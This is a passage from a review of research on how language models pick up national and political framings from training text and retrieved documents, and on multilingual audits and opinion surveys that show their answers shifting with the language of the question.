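On the other hand, the amount of text was tiny. The first 6,400 examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, while the Apertus models learned from 15 trillion. The experiment also tested only text that the government had scripted and did not measure the effect of censorship.

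A more realistic test would be to train two models on the same large Chinese corpus, with the state-coordinated wording removed from one copy. The overall difference between the models would probably be much smaller than in this experiment. But it might still be noticeable for questions about Xi Jinping or the party, topics where such wording is much more common.

The judge may also have made errors. In a separate study of commercial models, the same team compared GPT-4o's and Claude's choices with those of human assistants and found that correcting for the two models' errors changed the results little. This is reassuring for the Llama experiment, which used the same questions, but the answers in the separate study came from much more fluent models.

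Other training experiments suggest that models inherit political views from text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* cites Feng and colleagues (2023), who found that language models reflect political biases in their training corpora and that these biases affect tasks such as detecting hate speech. It also cites a 2024 study by Kai Chen and colleagues, in which a small amount of ideologically slanted post-training data shifted a model's positions, even on topics the data did not cover. Feng and colleagues studied political leanings rather than national framings, but the same mechanism could produce both.

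### The missing experiments

The clearest test of inheritance would be to train identical models from scratch, each on text from a single country or a single Wikipedia edition. A limited search for such experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none, although some may exist. In the closest experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues trained small models from scratch and found that adding a second language shifted the associations of English words. They varied the language of the text but not its country.

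*The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) compares GPT-4 with a finished model from a Chinese company. It trains no models, although it describes itself as a study of "cross-corpus training". The two companies used different corpora and different post-training, so either could explain a difference in the models' values.

An experiment that kept the language constant would be especially useful. For example, researchers could train one small model on Chinese text from mainland websites and another on the same amount of text from Taiwanese websites, after converting both to the same script. If the models described Taiwan's status differently, language could not explain the difference.

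None of the training experiments described here varied religious text, so the evidence that models inherit religious framings is indirect. This gap is significant because Chen found that Wikipedia editions differed most on religion. Researchers could test for inheritance directly by training one model on a small language's corpus with many biblical pages and another on a version with fewer, then asking both about prayer or sacrifice.

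### Letting a model read state media

A model can also repeat a national framing from documents it looks up while answering, a process called retrieval. Usually a search program turns the question and the documents into embeddings, then picks the documents whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the question's.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tested what happens when those documents come from state media. It used BorderLines, a 2024 dataset by Li and colleagues with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question asks which of the claimant countries a territory belongs to. The model answers in the claimants' languages and in English, so questions about Crimea are in Russian, Ukrainian and English.

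The benchmark has three scores. Each starts from a comparison of two answers, which counts as 100 if they name the same country and 0 if they don't.

- **Factuality** is how often the English answer matches the one recorded from Wikipedia.
- **Consistency** is how often answers in different languages match each other.
- **Geopolitical bias** compares how often answers match Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory (C) and in the languages of the other claimants (N). The formula is (C − N) / N.

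For example, suppose country A controls an island that B and C also claim, and Wikipedia assigns it to A. A model answers "A" in English and in the languages of A and C, but "B" in the language of B. Its factuality is 100. Three of the six pairs of answers match, so its consistency is 50. Its match with Wikipedia is 100 in A's language and averages 50 in the languages of B and C, so the bias is (100 − 50) / 50 = 1, or 100 percent.

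The name "factuality" overstates what the score measures, which is agreement with Wikipedia. Wikipedia is a reasonable reference point, but its answers aren't neutral facts, because the dispute is often about whether a territory belongs to the country that controls it or the country with the stronger legal claim.

The researchers varied the documents in two ways. They used either a country's English-language state media, which mostly address foreign readers, or its state media in other languages, which mostly address people at home. They also either pooled the outlets of all the claimants or used only those from the country associated with the question's language, so that a question in Russian retrieved only Russian outlets. This restriction resembles the situation in languages such as Belarusian, where state media make up an unusually large share of the web.

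The test covered four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B. Retrieving from Wikipedia raised factuality in seven of eight model-setting combinations and left it unchanged in the eighth. Retrieving from state media lowered factuality in eight of 16 combinations, left it unchanged in six and raised it in two.

Bias rose most when a model answered in a country's language after reading only that country's English-language outlets. For Llama 3.1 and Command-R it exceeded 100 percent, meaning that answers in the controlling country's language agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often as answers in the other claimants' languages. Bias probably rose because the models' answers favored the government whose articles they had just read, although the scores do not measure this directly.

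Surprisingly, English articles had a stronger effect than articles in the language of the question. The paper suggests that articles for foreign readers may argue a government's case more forcefully, that models may accept one-sided claims more readily in English, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by translating the domestic articles into English and rerunning the test. If the translations had as much influence as the original English articles, the language would be the main cause.

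Pooling the outlets of all the claimants made every model's answers less biased and more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest factuality, measured by agreement with Wikipedia. This may be because the country with the most articles has the most influence on a pooled search. In English, for instance, Russian outlets supply nearly all the statements on most Crimea-related topics in the collection. A system can therefore give the same answer in every language and still repeat one government's account.

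### How the language of a question selects the sources

The limited setting assumes that a question leads to documents from one country. In practice this can happen unintentionally, because search programs and models both favour documents in the language of the question.

Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, showed this with documents about a fictional festival and a fictional war. Real conflicts would have made the results hard to interpret, because a model might already know about them or refuse to discuss them. The researchers wrote two versions for each topic, with conflicting facts about the festival and opposing accounts of the war, and translated them into English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic.

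They first tested the search step, with eight embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Voyage. On average, 68 percent of the ten highest-ranked documents were in the language of the question. The collection had the same content in all five languages, so the share would have been about 20 percent if the search had ignored language. Most documents in other languages would therefore never reach the model that writes the answer.

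The researchers then skipped the search and gave models two conflicting documents directly, in various combinations of languages. They compared each answer with the two documents to see which it drew on. Models tended to use the document in the language of the question when the other was in a different language. Overall, 42 percent of answers drew mainly on a document in the language of the question and 30 percent on one in another language. Another 9 percent combined both, and the rest matched neither.

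The preference depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Used the document in the question's language | Used the document in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, such as "tell me everything about the festival" | 57% | 25% |
| About a fact on which the documents conflict | 35% | 12% |
| About a fact that only one document contains | 41% | 40% |
| Asking the model to choose between two stated facts | 29% | 28% |
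| Neutral question about the war | 45% | 34% |
| Question that assumes one side's account of the war | 43% | 36% |

The preference almost disappeared when only one document contained the answer, or when the question included both versions of a fact. The models could use foreign-language documents, but used them less when the question left the choice of document open. Someone who has read only one country's account may not know enough to ask about the other side's claims.

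When neither document was in the language of the question, models preferred languages with more text online. They used English documents most often (49 percent) and Arabic ones least often (40 percent). The search programs were less predictable. Some of Voyage's embedding models preferred Arabic documents, but that preference changed in a version with additional instruction training. A search program may therefore favour a language because of how its developer trained it rather than how much text exists in that language.

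The fictional documents make the cause clear, but the size of the effect in real use remains uncertain. The documents were machine translations with identical content, while real Hindi and Chinese articles on a border clash would differ in length, sources and detail. The researchers also translated the answers back into English before scoring them, which could have introduced errors.

The models in both retrieval studies date from 2024 or earlier, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* leaves testing newer models to later work. Current chatbots often run several searches per question, and developers could easily make them search in more than one language. The percentages may therefore be out of date, but the problem would remain in any system that searches only in the user's language.

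Retrieval also complicates audits of deployed chatbots. If a chatbot gives different answers about a border in Hindi and in Chinese, it may have inherited two framings in training, or it may have found different web pages. Researchers can distinguish these causes by turning off web search or recording which pages the chatbot used.

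## Asking deployed models the same political question in many languages

Training Llama 2 on scripted news changed its Chinese answers about China more than its English ones. If commercial models learned from similar text, they should also give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Researchers test such predictions with audits, asking one model the same question in several languages and comparing the answers. Since the model stays the same, a consistent difference must come from the language of the question or from something that changes with it, such as the wording of the translation.

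The three largest audits described here queried models through APIs rather than chat apps, so the models probably answered from what they had learned in training, without searching the web.

### Questions about China in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues began by testing GPT-3.5 on 261 questions they wrote in Chinese and English, 70 of them about China. The questions included whether a leader such as Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether an institution such as China's National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp".

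For each question, nine research assistants compared the answer to the Chinese version with the answer to the English one and chose whichever reflected more positively on its subject. The researchers translated one of the answers so that both appeared in the same language, to hide which was which. They registered the design in advance.

On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese version 75.3 percent of the time. On the other questions they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

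However, that second average combines opposing preferences across the 191 other questions, which covered Russia and North Korea as well as the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. Most assistants preferred the Chinese answer on some of these questions and the English answer on others. Language therefore seems to have affected answers about other countries too, but in both directions.

A larger test put 828 questions about six countries to four models and used an LLM to judge the answers. The table shows how often the judge rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China.

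| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

For questions about Russia and North Korea, the judge chose the Chinese answer between 53.5 and 77.8 percent of the time. Results for the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. This is consistent with models inheriting a framing from Chinese political text, because Chinese state media also defend other authoritarian governments. Praise for Kim Jong Un would be less likely if the models were only producing answers that please Chinese readers.

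Within each company's pair of models, the larger one had the bigger gap. Larger models memorize more of their training text, which could explain this. But they may also write clearer answers, which would make a small slant easier for the judge to detect.

### Questions from real users

Researchers' questions can be blunter than the ones people normally ask, so Waight and colleagues repeated the test with 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in return for free access. They added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and all the models gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

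The team also looked at what people want when they raise Chinese politics with ChatGPT. They estimate that about 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat begin with the subject. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 wanted information or an opinion.

Asking for an essay complicates the result, because Chinese school essays about the party normally praise it. A model that follows this convention in Chinese but not in English would produce a gap even if its direct answers were the same in both languages. Testing essay requests and direct questions separately would show how much of the gap comes from essay conventions.

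### Press freedom in 37 countries

China could be a special case, so Waight and colleagues extended the audit to 37 other countries. In each one, at least 70 percent of the national language's speakers live in the country, as with Polish in Poland, so the country's own media should supply much of the political text in that language. This threshold excludes countries such as Egypt and Mexico, which share a language with many others.

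For each country, the researchers asked roughly 134 questions, such as whether its courts are trustworthy, in both English and the national language. An LLM judge then chose which answer was more favourable to the country. The researchers compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, in which Reporters Without Borders scores countries from 0 to 100.

The judge preferred the answer in a country's national language more often when the country had less press freedom. In the freest countries, the two Claude models showed little difference between the languages, while OpenAI's models tended to be less favourable in the national language. The pattern may therefore come partly from critical journalism in free countries, not only from praise in countries where the press is controlled.

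Several checks support the result:

- **Questions about other countries.** When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, the pattern mostly disappeared. The models were therefore not simply more positive about everything in languages such as Turkmen. They were somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of less free countries.
- **A different comparison language.** The pattern remained when Spanish replaced English. It also remained with Chinese, except for Claude 3 Sonnet.
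- **Other measures of media freedom.** Five measures from another research project gave similar results, although a government's technical capacity to censor the internet was a weaker predictor.

Press freedom is still not the only possible cause. The six freest countries are all in northern Europe, and the six least free are India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. The two groups also differ in wealth, in how much text they publish online and perhaps in how readily people criticise their own country in writing. Comparing neighbouring countries with similar incomes but different press laws would be more convincing.

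The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders. Waight and colleagues attribute this to the models' reluctance to judge politicians, especially Claude's. The choice of leaders may also have contributed. For most countries, the researchers asked about two politicians in power and two from the opposition. State-controlled media would probably praise the first pair and attack the second, so the two effects could cancel out.

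These audits used models from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues have since replicated both the China audit and the 37-country audit with the newest models available when the study appeared in 2026, so the gap is not limited to older models.

### When the American answer wins

Waight and colleagues also tested a factual subject, childhood vaccination, on which governments publish different schedules. They asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at how many months old a child should receive a given dose. The questions did not name a country.

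The models mostly gave the American schedule. Even for doses that the local health authority recommends at a different age, they gave the American age 51 to 69 percent of the time. GPT-4o had an estimated 8 percent chance of giving the local age for a country that is home to 60 percent of its language's speakers, and a 17 percent chance for a country that is home to 98 percent of them.

The American vaccine schedule is also common elsewhere, so not every answer that matches it came from American text. But the result supports the idea that models can merge national sources into one dominant account. A model may therefore change its answer about a government with the language of the question but still give a mostly American answer about a vaccine.

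### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested a single subject, Russia's war in Ukraine, in far more languages, using ten pairs of statements. In one pair, the first statement blames NATO's expansion for the war and the second blames Russia's expansionist foreign policy. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rated their agreement with all 20 statements ten times in every language, which produced 67,200 scores.

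Chupilkin combined the scores for each language into a balance:

balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance runs from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (fully pro-Russian). For instance, if a model's average agreement is 20 for the pro-Russian statements and 80 for the pro-Ukrainian ones, the balance is −60. If the model agrees slightly more with everything in another language, giving 25 and 85, the balance is still −60. Pairing the statements therefore removes the effect of a general tendency to agree.

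| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The balance favoured Ukraine in all 112 languages, but how strongly varied with the language. Ukrainian had the most pro-Ukrainian score.

Russian was much less extreme. Chupilkin also gave each country a score by averaging the scores of its official languages, and the mean across countries was −47.9. Russian scored only about 3 points closer to the Russian side than that mean. The difference would probably be much larger if the models mostly repeated Russian state media when answering in Russian. But state media make up only a small share of Russian web text, and people outside Russia, including many Ukrainians, also write in Russian. Post-training may have limited the difference too.

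### Opinion polls, UN votes and aid

Chupilkin then compared the country scores with three independent measures. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Countries | Correlation with balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a favourable view of Russia (Pew Research Center, 2024) | 35 | 0.57 |
| Lack of support for Ukraine in six UN votes, 2022–2023 | 183 | 0.38 |
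| Aid to Ukraine relative to GDP | 41 | −0.71 |

In countries whose languages produced answers closer to the Russian side, people tended to view Russia more favourably, and governments tended to give Ukraine less support at the UN and less aid. All three models showed these relationships, and removing any one pair of statements barely changed them.

The correlations are less precise than they appear. Chupilkin's 95 percent interval for the correlation with opinion polls, 0.44 to 0.62, reflects only variation in the statements and the models' answers, with the 35 countries held fixed. If the countries were treated as a sample, a standard interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.76. Even that is probably too narrow, because neighbouring countries often share both languages and alliances.

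Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may have spread each side's account into many languages and from there into training data. A simpler explanation is that Poles, most of whom support Ukraine, wrote most of the Polish text about the war. The models would have inherited a framing either way, but only the first explanation requires a deliberate campaign.

### Whether weak command of a language explains the scores

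A model that barely understands a statement may give it a score near the middle. Suppose that in a language it knows well, a model scores its agreement with the pro-Russian side at 20 and with the opposing side at 80. If poor understanding in another language moves both scores halfway to 50, they become 35 and 65, and the balance moves from −60 to −30. The answers would then look more favourable to Russia even though the model had not become more pro-Russian.

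Some of the results fit this explanation. Sango, the language with the score closest to zero, has very little text online. The Central African Republic had the most Russia-leaning country score, −38.3. If that is the average of its two official languages, French and Sango, then French must have scored about −49, slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country, and the country's position would be due entirely to Sango. The Maldives and Laos, whose languages also have little text online, ranked near the same end.

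But weak command of a language cannot explain the whole pattern. The models know Russian and Mandarin well, yet they scored closer to zero in both than in Swedish. Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian have far fewer speakers than Russian, but Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia were the most pro-Ukrainian countries after Ukraine.

The correlation with aid is also less likely to be affected by the models' weak command of some languages, because most of the 41 donors are wealthy countries whose languages the models handle well. Weak command could explain more of the UN comparison, which includes many African and Asian countries with small languages.

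None of the paper's checks measures the models' proficiency in each language, so they do not rule out this explanation. One check leaves out countries that use English, French or Spanish, but that makes small languages a larger part of the sample. A better test would have the models rate pairs of true and false statements about geography in the same languages. If the gap between the ratings of true and false statements also shrank in Sango, the Sango result would be weak evidence about the war.

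### Who gets credit for an invention

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, studied disputed inventions, where counting the names in an answer is easier than judging its tone. They asked 11 models about 21 inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. Some questions were open, such as who invented the radio, while others named two candidates. Another language model recorded which candidates each of the 75,896 answers mentioned.

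The researchers linked each candidate to the language of the country that mainly supports the claim. The table compares answers in that language with answers in the other 11.

| Candidate | Invention or discovery | Language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Guglielmo Marconi | Radio | Italian | 100% | 98% |
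| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Alexander Graham Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100% | 100% |
| Nicolae Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
| Carl Wilhelm Scheele | Oxygen | Swedish | 86% | 87% |

Popov had the largest gain, 37 percentage points. Marconi's name appeared in 98 percent of answers outside Italian, so most Russian answers must have mentioned both men rather than replacing Marconi with Popov, as Chen's summary of the study might suggest. The models also usually acknowledged the disputes, and only 4.6 percent of all answers presented one person as the undisputed inventor.

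Asking in English could not make the models name Bell and Newton much more often, because nearly every answer already named them. Other candidates linked to English were named less often, but asking in English still made little difference. For example, answers named Nikola Tesla as a radio pioneer 72 percent of the time in English and 71 percent in other languages. The models seem to name the best-known English-language figures in every language, while they name Popov much more reliably in Russian.

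Overall, asking in a candidate's language multiplied the odds of a model naming that person by 1.8, with other factors such as answer length held constant. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For open questions alone, the odds were 3.0 times as high. The effect is smaller when a question already names two candidates, because the models usually repeat both names.

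### The control case

Guey and colleagues included magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) as a control. Its three main claimants, Raymond Damadian, Paul Lauterbur and Peter Mansfield, are all linked to English, so no language should favour one claimant's country over another's. A large effect of language for MRI would suggest that something other than national memory was producing the results.

English answers named the three men only 2 to 4 percentage points more often than answers in other languages, possibly because English texts discuss them more. Gains of around 5 points elsewhere in the study are therefore weak evidence of a national framing, but the gains for Popov, Bi Sheng and Santos-Dumont are far too large to dismiss this way.

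Not every lesser-known candidate gained. Asking in Romanian did not help Paulescu, and asking in Swedish or Danish did not clearly help the candidates from those countries. One possible reason is that these languages have less text, so the models depend more on what they learned in English. Korean is an exception, since asking in Korean raised the rate for Choe Yun-ui, a Korean candidate for movable type, from 59 to 71 percent.

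The researchers also tested whether the amount of text about a person explains the gains. Accounting for the size of each candidate's Wikipedia article in the language of the question reduced the odds ratio only from 1.59 to 1.50. But the size of one encyclopedia article is a poor measure of how much text about a person appears in the schoolbooks, news reports and anniversary pages in a training corpus. Counting how often each name appears near the word for "radio" in FineWeb2's Russian and Italian text would be much more informative.

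### Conflict deaths and a disputed document

The language of a question can also affect the numbers in a model's answer. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish–Kurdish one. The estimates were on average 27 percent lower, with a margin of 11 percentage points, in the attacker's language (Hebrew or Turkish) than in the language of the group attacked.

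In these cases the model may have learned different facts from sources in each language. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, reduced this problem by giving models the text to discuss. Equivalent Russian and Ukrainian prompts about the same Ukrainian civil society document produced ideologically different analyses. This suggests that the prompt's language can affect how a model interprets a text as well as which facts it recalls, although one document is too few to tell how often this happens.

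### Other possible causes of a language gap

Translation could cause part of the gap, because two words for "autocrat" can have the same dictionary meaning but differ in how harsh they sound. Chupilkin's translations are especially uncertain, since only software checked them. Guey and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to translation errors, because questions such as who invented the telephone are hard to mistranslate.

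Answer length could also influence the results. Longer answers name more inventors, and LLM judges tend to prefer them. In the invention study, however, answers in a candidate's own language were slightly shorter than the others. Chupilkin asked for numerical scores, so length could not affect those results directly.

The LLM judge may also affect the results. In the 37-country audit, the results for the Claude models were weaker when the judge read the answers in the national language instead of English. But an LLM judge cannot account for the whole China gap, because human raters found it too.

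A model might also treat the language as a clue about who is asking and adjust its answer to suit that person. Researchers could test this by asking in English while telling the model that the user lives in China. If the answers became as favourable as its answers in Chinese, the model would be adapting to its audience, and the language itself would matter less.

These problems also affect questionnaire audits. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, warns against reading its estimates as a pure causal effect of language.

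Guey and colleagues could not separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's language, because 99 percent of the answers in their data were in the language of the question. They propose varying the language of the question while keeping the language of the answer fixed. If a Russian question still brought up Popov when the model had to answer in English, the language of the question alone would be enough to trigger the Russian account.

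None of these audits traces an answer to a particular text. They also test only finished models, so they cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. With an open model such as Apertus, researchers could ask the same questions before and after post-training and search the training text for passages that resemble the answers.

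## Opinion surveys and political tests given to models in different languages

The audits on governments, wars and inventions mostly compare a model's answers with each other, so they rarely show whether its Polish answers resemble what Poles think. Researchers test this by giving models questionnaires written for people and comparing their answers with those of human respondents. A model's answers usually change with the language of the question, but changing the language alone rarely brings them closer to the opinions of its speakers.

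### How a model takes a values survey

The most common source of questions is the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and government. Social scientists summarise its results on a map with two axes. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) explains that secular-rational values put less emphasis on religion, family and authority than traditional values do, while survival values emphasise economic and physical security. In 2024 Tao and colleagues placed GPT models on this map and found that their default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. However, most early studies questioned models only in English, so they did not show how models would answer in other languages.

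Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 of the survey's questions to four models in seven languages. The model had to choose one of the listed answers. The researchers then checked whether changing the language had moved its answer towards those of people who took the survey in that language:

alignment = d(English answer, people) − d(answer in the other language, people)

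For questions with ordered answers, d is the average number of steps between the model's answer and people's answers, divided by the largest possible number of steps.

Suppose a question has five options, and 60 percent of people who answered in Hindi chose option 1 while 40 percent chose option 2. A model that picks option 3 in English is on average 1.6 steps from their answers, so d is 1.6 / 4 = 0.40. If it picks option 2 in Hindi, d falls to 0.15 and the alignment is +0.25. If it picks option 4, d rises to 0.65 and the alignment is −0.25. Both changes are one step, but only the first brings the model's answer closer to those of the Hindi speakers.

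The table shows how far answers moved when only the language changed, and how much closer this brought them to the answers of people who speak that language. The last column gives the alignment when the researchers instead asked, in the same language, how someone from a particular country would answer.

| Model | Size of change, language only | Alignment, language only | Alignment, asked to predict |
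|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | +0.012 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | +0.034 |

Changing the language moved the models' answers by more than a tenth of the scale, but almost none of that movement was towards the answers of the language's speakers. The models' predictions of those speakers' answers did move closer, so the models have learned something about what people in these countries think, but a question's language alone is not enough to make them answer as those people do. The predictions improved most on religion, and least on trust in institutions and on democracy.

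A model could have learned from English articles that Jordanians are religious, so the predictions do not show that it inherited a country's own framing.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, report a more favourable result for prompts in the native language. They told models to answer as people from a given country and background, such as age or income, and compared the probability of each answer with the share of real respondents who chose it. Native-language prompts, tested in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, generally improved the match, although this depended on the model. Language may therefore help once a model has been told whom to represent. Across all 59 countries in the study, the match was better for richer countries.

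### Moral differences between countries

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, examined whether a model preserves the differences between countries. They gave GPT-4o mini 13 survey questions about how justifiable an action is, such as divorce or taking a bribe, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model answered each question ten times in every language used for the survey. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of interviews conducted in each. In Switzerland's score, for example, the German answers count for about 70 percent, the French for 25 percent and the Italian for 5 percent.

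They then calculated how far apart each pair of countries was, first with people's answers and then with the model's:

distance = √(average squared difference across the questions)

For example, if people in one country rate abortion 7 and divorce 8, and people in another rate them 3 and 4, the countries are 4 points apart on each question. If the model answers 6 and 7 in one language and 5 and 6 in the other, its answers are only 1 point apart.

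The model's answers varied between languages, but they did not reproduce the pattern of differences between countries. Distances shrank mainly between the rest of the world and the countries that the researchers class as Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The results depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject | The model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Tax cheating, bribes, fare dodging, false benefit claims | Much stricter, with near-total condemnation in every language |
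| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Clustered around Western values, although countries differ widely |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside the West, with no consistent direction for Western countries |
| Political violence | More accepting and more varied, although people almost everywhere reject it |

The model's answers were similar across languages on the personal questions, even though countries disagree on them, but differed on political violence, where countries agree. National opinion therefore cannot explain the differences on political violence. Vicario and colleagues suggest that these depend on how the model interprets the term "political violence", which could easily vary with the translation.

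The paper contradicts itself on the personal questions. One passage describes the model as stricter than people outside the West. But Western respondents accept these behaviours more, so if the model's answers cluster around Western values, it should be more permissive than people outside the West. The more permissive reading fits the rest of the paper better.

The method also gives identical scores to twelve countries and territories in the data, including Mexico and Argentina, because all their interviews were held in Spanish. This would hide any difference between Mexican and Argentine framings, but it does not explain why Western and non-Western countries moved closer together. The study tested only one small, older model, although the results for GPT-5.4 and the other newer models are in the same direction.

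### The Political Compass Test in many languages

Many other studies use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. Every answer carries a weight, and the weights produce two coordinates:

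economic = sum of economic weights / 8 + 0.38

social = sum of social weights / 19.5 + 2.41

If a model's economic weights add up to −40, its economic coordinate is −40 / 8 + 0.38 = −4.62. Fewer than 20 statements count towards this axis, so a few changed answers can shift the coordinate noticeably. The test also has no representative national samples. Different coordinates in different languages therefore show that a model's answers vary, but not whether they resemble the opinions of people who speak those languages.

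Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the political compass*, gave the Political Compass test to 15 widely used models in the official languages of the 50 most populous countries. They sometimes also told the model to take on a nationality. Language strongly influenced the results, though less so for smaller models. According to *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which reviews the study, a model's positions were spread about two and a half times as widely across languages as across nationalities.

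Wedgwood and colleagues found that naming a country changed answers to survey questions more than changing the language did. Helwe and colleagues found the opposite, but they used machine translations, and translation errors may have inflated the effect of language. The two studies also used different models and questions, which may explain why their results differ.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the test's official versions in 14 languages. Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers in most languages, though answers in Turkish, Polish, Persian and Slovenian often did not follow this pattern. In the larger version of Aya Expanse, answers in nearly all the languages clustered tightly in the libertarian left, but 53 of the 91 language pairs differed significantly on the social axis, compared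 with 28 in the smaller version. These counts do not measure the size of the differences, because a model that answers consistently can produce significant differences between languages even when its answers in them are close together.

Low-resource languages are harder to test. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) had 13 models write opinions in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi, then used a classifier to convert the opinions into degrees of agreement. GPT models scored as libertarian-left in English but authoritarian-left in the Pakistani languages.

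This could reflect Pakistani training text, but it could also reflect the test itself, because the researchers adapted the statements to Pakistani politics for the five local languages and used the original test for English. Giving the models the adapted statements in English as well would separate the effect of language from that of the statements. The classifier could also introduce errors if it is less accurate on religious and political language in Balochi than in English.

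### Testing the test

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* checks how much of the variation comes from the questionnaire. Five models took the official Political Compass Test four times each in English, Spanish and French. The table gives their economic and social coordinates, in that order.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7, −3.9 | −3.5, −3.2 | −0.9, +0.3 |
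| GPT-4o | −5.7, −5.3 | −5.7, −6.7 | −6.6, −7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7, −6.1 | −5.8, −6.7 | −7.4, −6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3, −6.0 | −6.3, −6.4 | −6.0, −6.7 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9, −5.3 | −6.6, −6.6 | −6.2, −7.4 |

Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and axis. These reversals don't necessarily reflect large shifts, because the three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of each other on the economic axis in English. GPT-3.5's shift in French is much harder to dismiss, at nearly five points on the economic axis.

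The researchers then repeated the test with new machine translations. Thirteen differences between languages had been robust, meaning that they did not depend on a few statements. Of these, 12 kept their direction and remained robust. The official translations therefore cannot explain the general result.

Rewording the statements within each language had a larger effect. GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish disappeared, and its shift in French fell from 4.8 to 2.6 points. Results on a second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, also differed between languages, but often for other models or in other directions. A claim such as "this model is further right in Spanish" may therefore hold only for one questionnaire, or even one wording of it.

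### Whether changing opinions in English changes them elsewhere

If a model had separate opinions for each language, changing its opinions in English should not change them in the others. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested this in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They started with 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, taken from European voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties. Only six of the 15 models answered consistently enough to analyse.

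Before any extra training, these six models showed no significant overall difference between English and the other languages. Answers differed by language on a few issues, such as environmental protection, which got stronger support in German, Spanish and Italian. Answers varied much more between models than between languages.

The researchers then trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of two of the models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on statements from English-language party manifestos, using 20,000 examples per version. Each example included one answer that agreed with a statement and one that disagreed, and the training raised the probability of the answer that fitted the chosen side.

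The models' opinions shifted in all five languages, usually by similar amounts. The main exception was Llama's right-leaning version, whose shifts on the welfare state differed significantly between languages. The models' opinionated summaries also generally moved in the trained direction.

This is good evidence that post-training in English can change political opinions in other Western European languages. It does not show whether English has a special role, because the researchers did not try training in Italian or German, or whether opinions would transfer as easily to Arabic or Chinese. The training on Chinese scripted news affected English less than Chinese, and Waight and colleagues attributed the pattern across languages to shared tokens. If they are right, opinions should transfer strongly between the five languages tested here, which share an alphabet and many words.

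### How far questionnaires can be trusted

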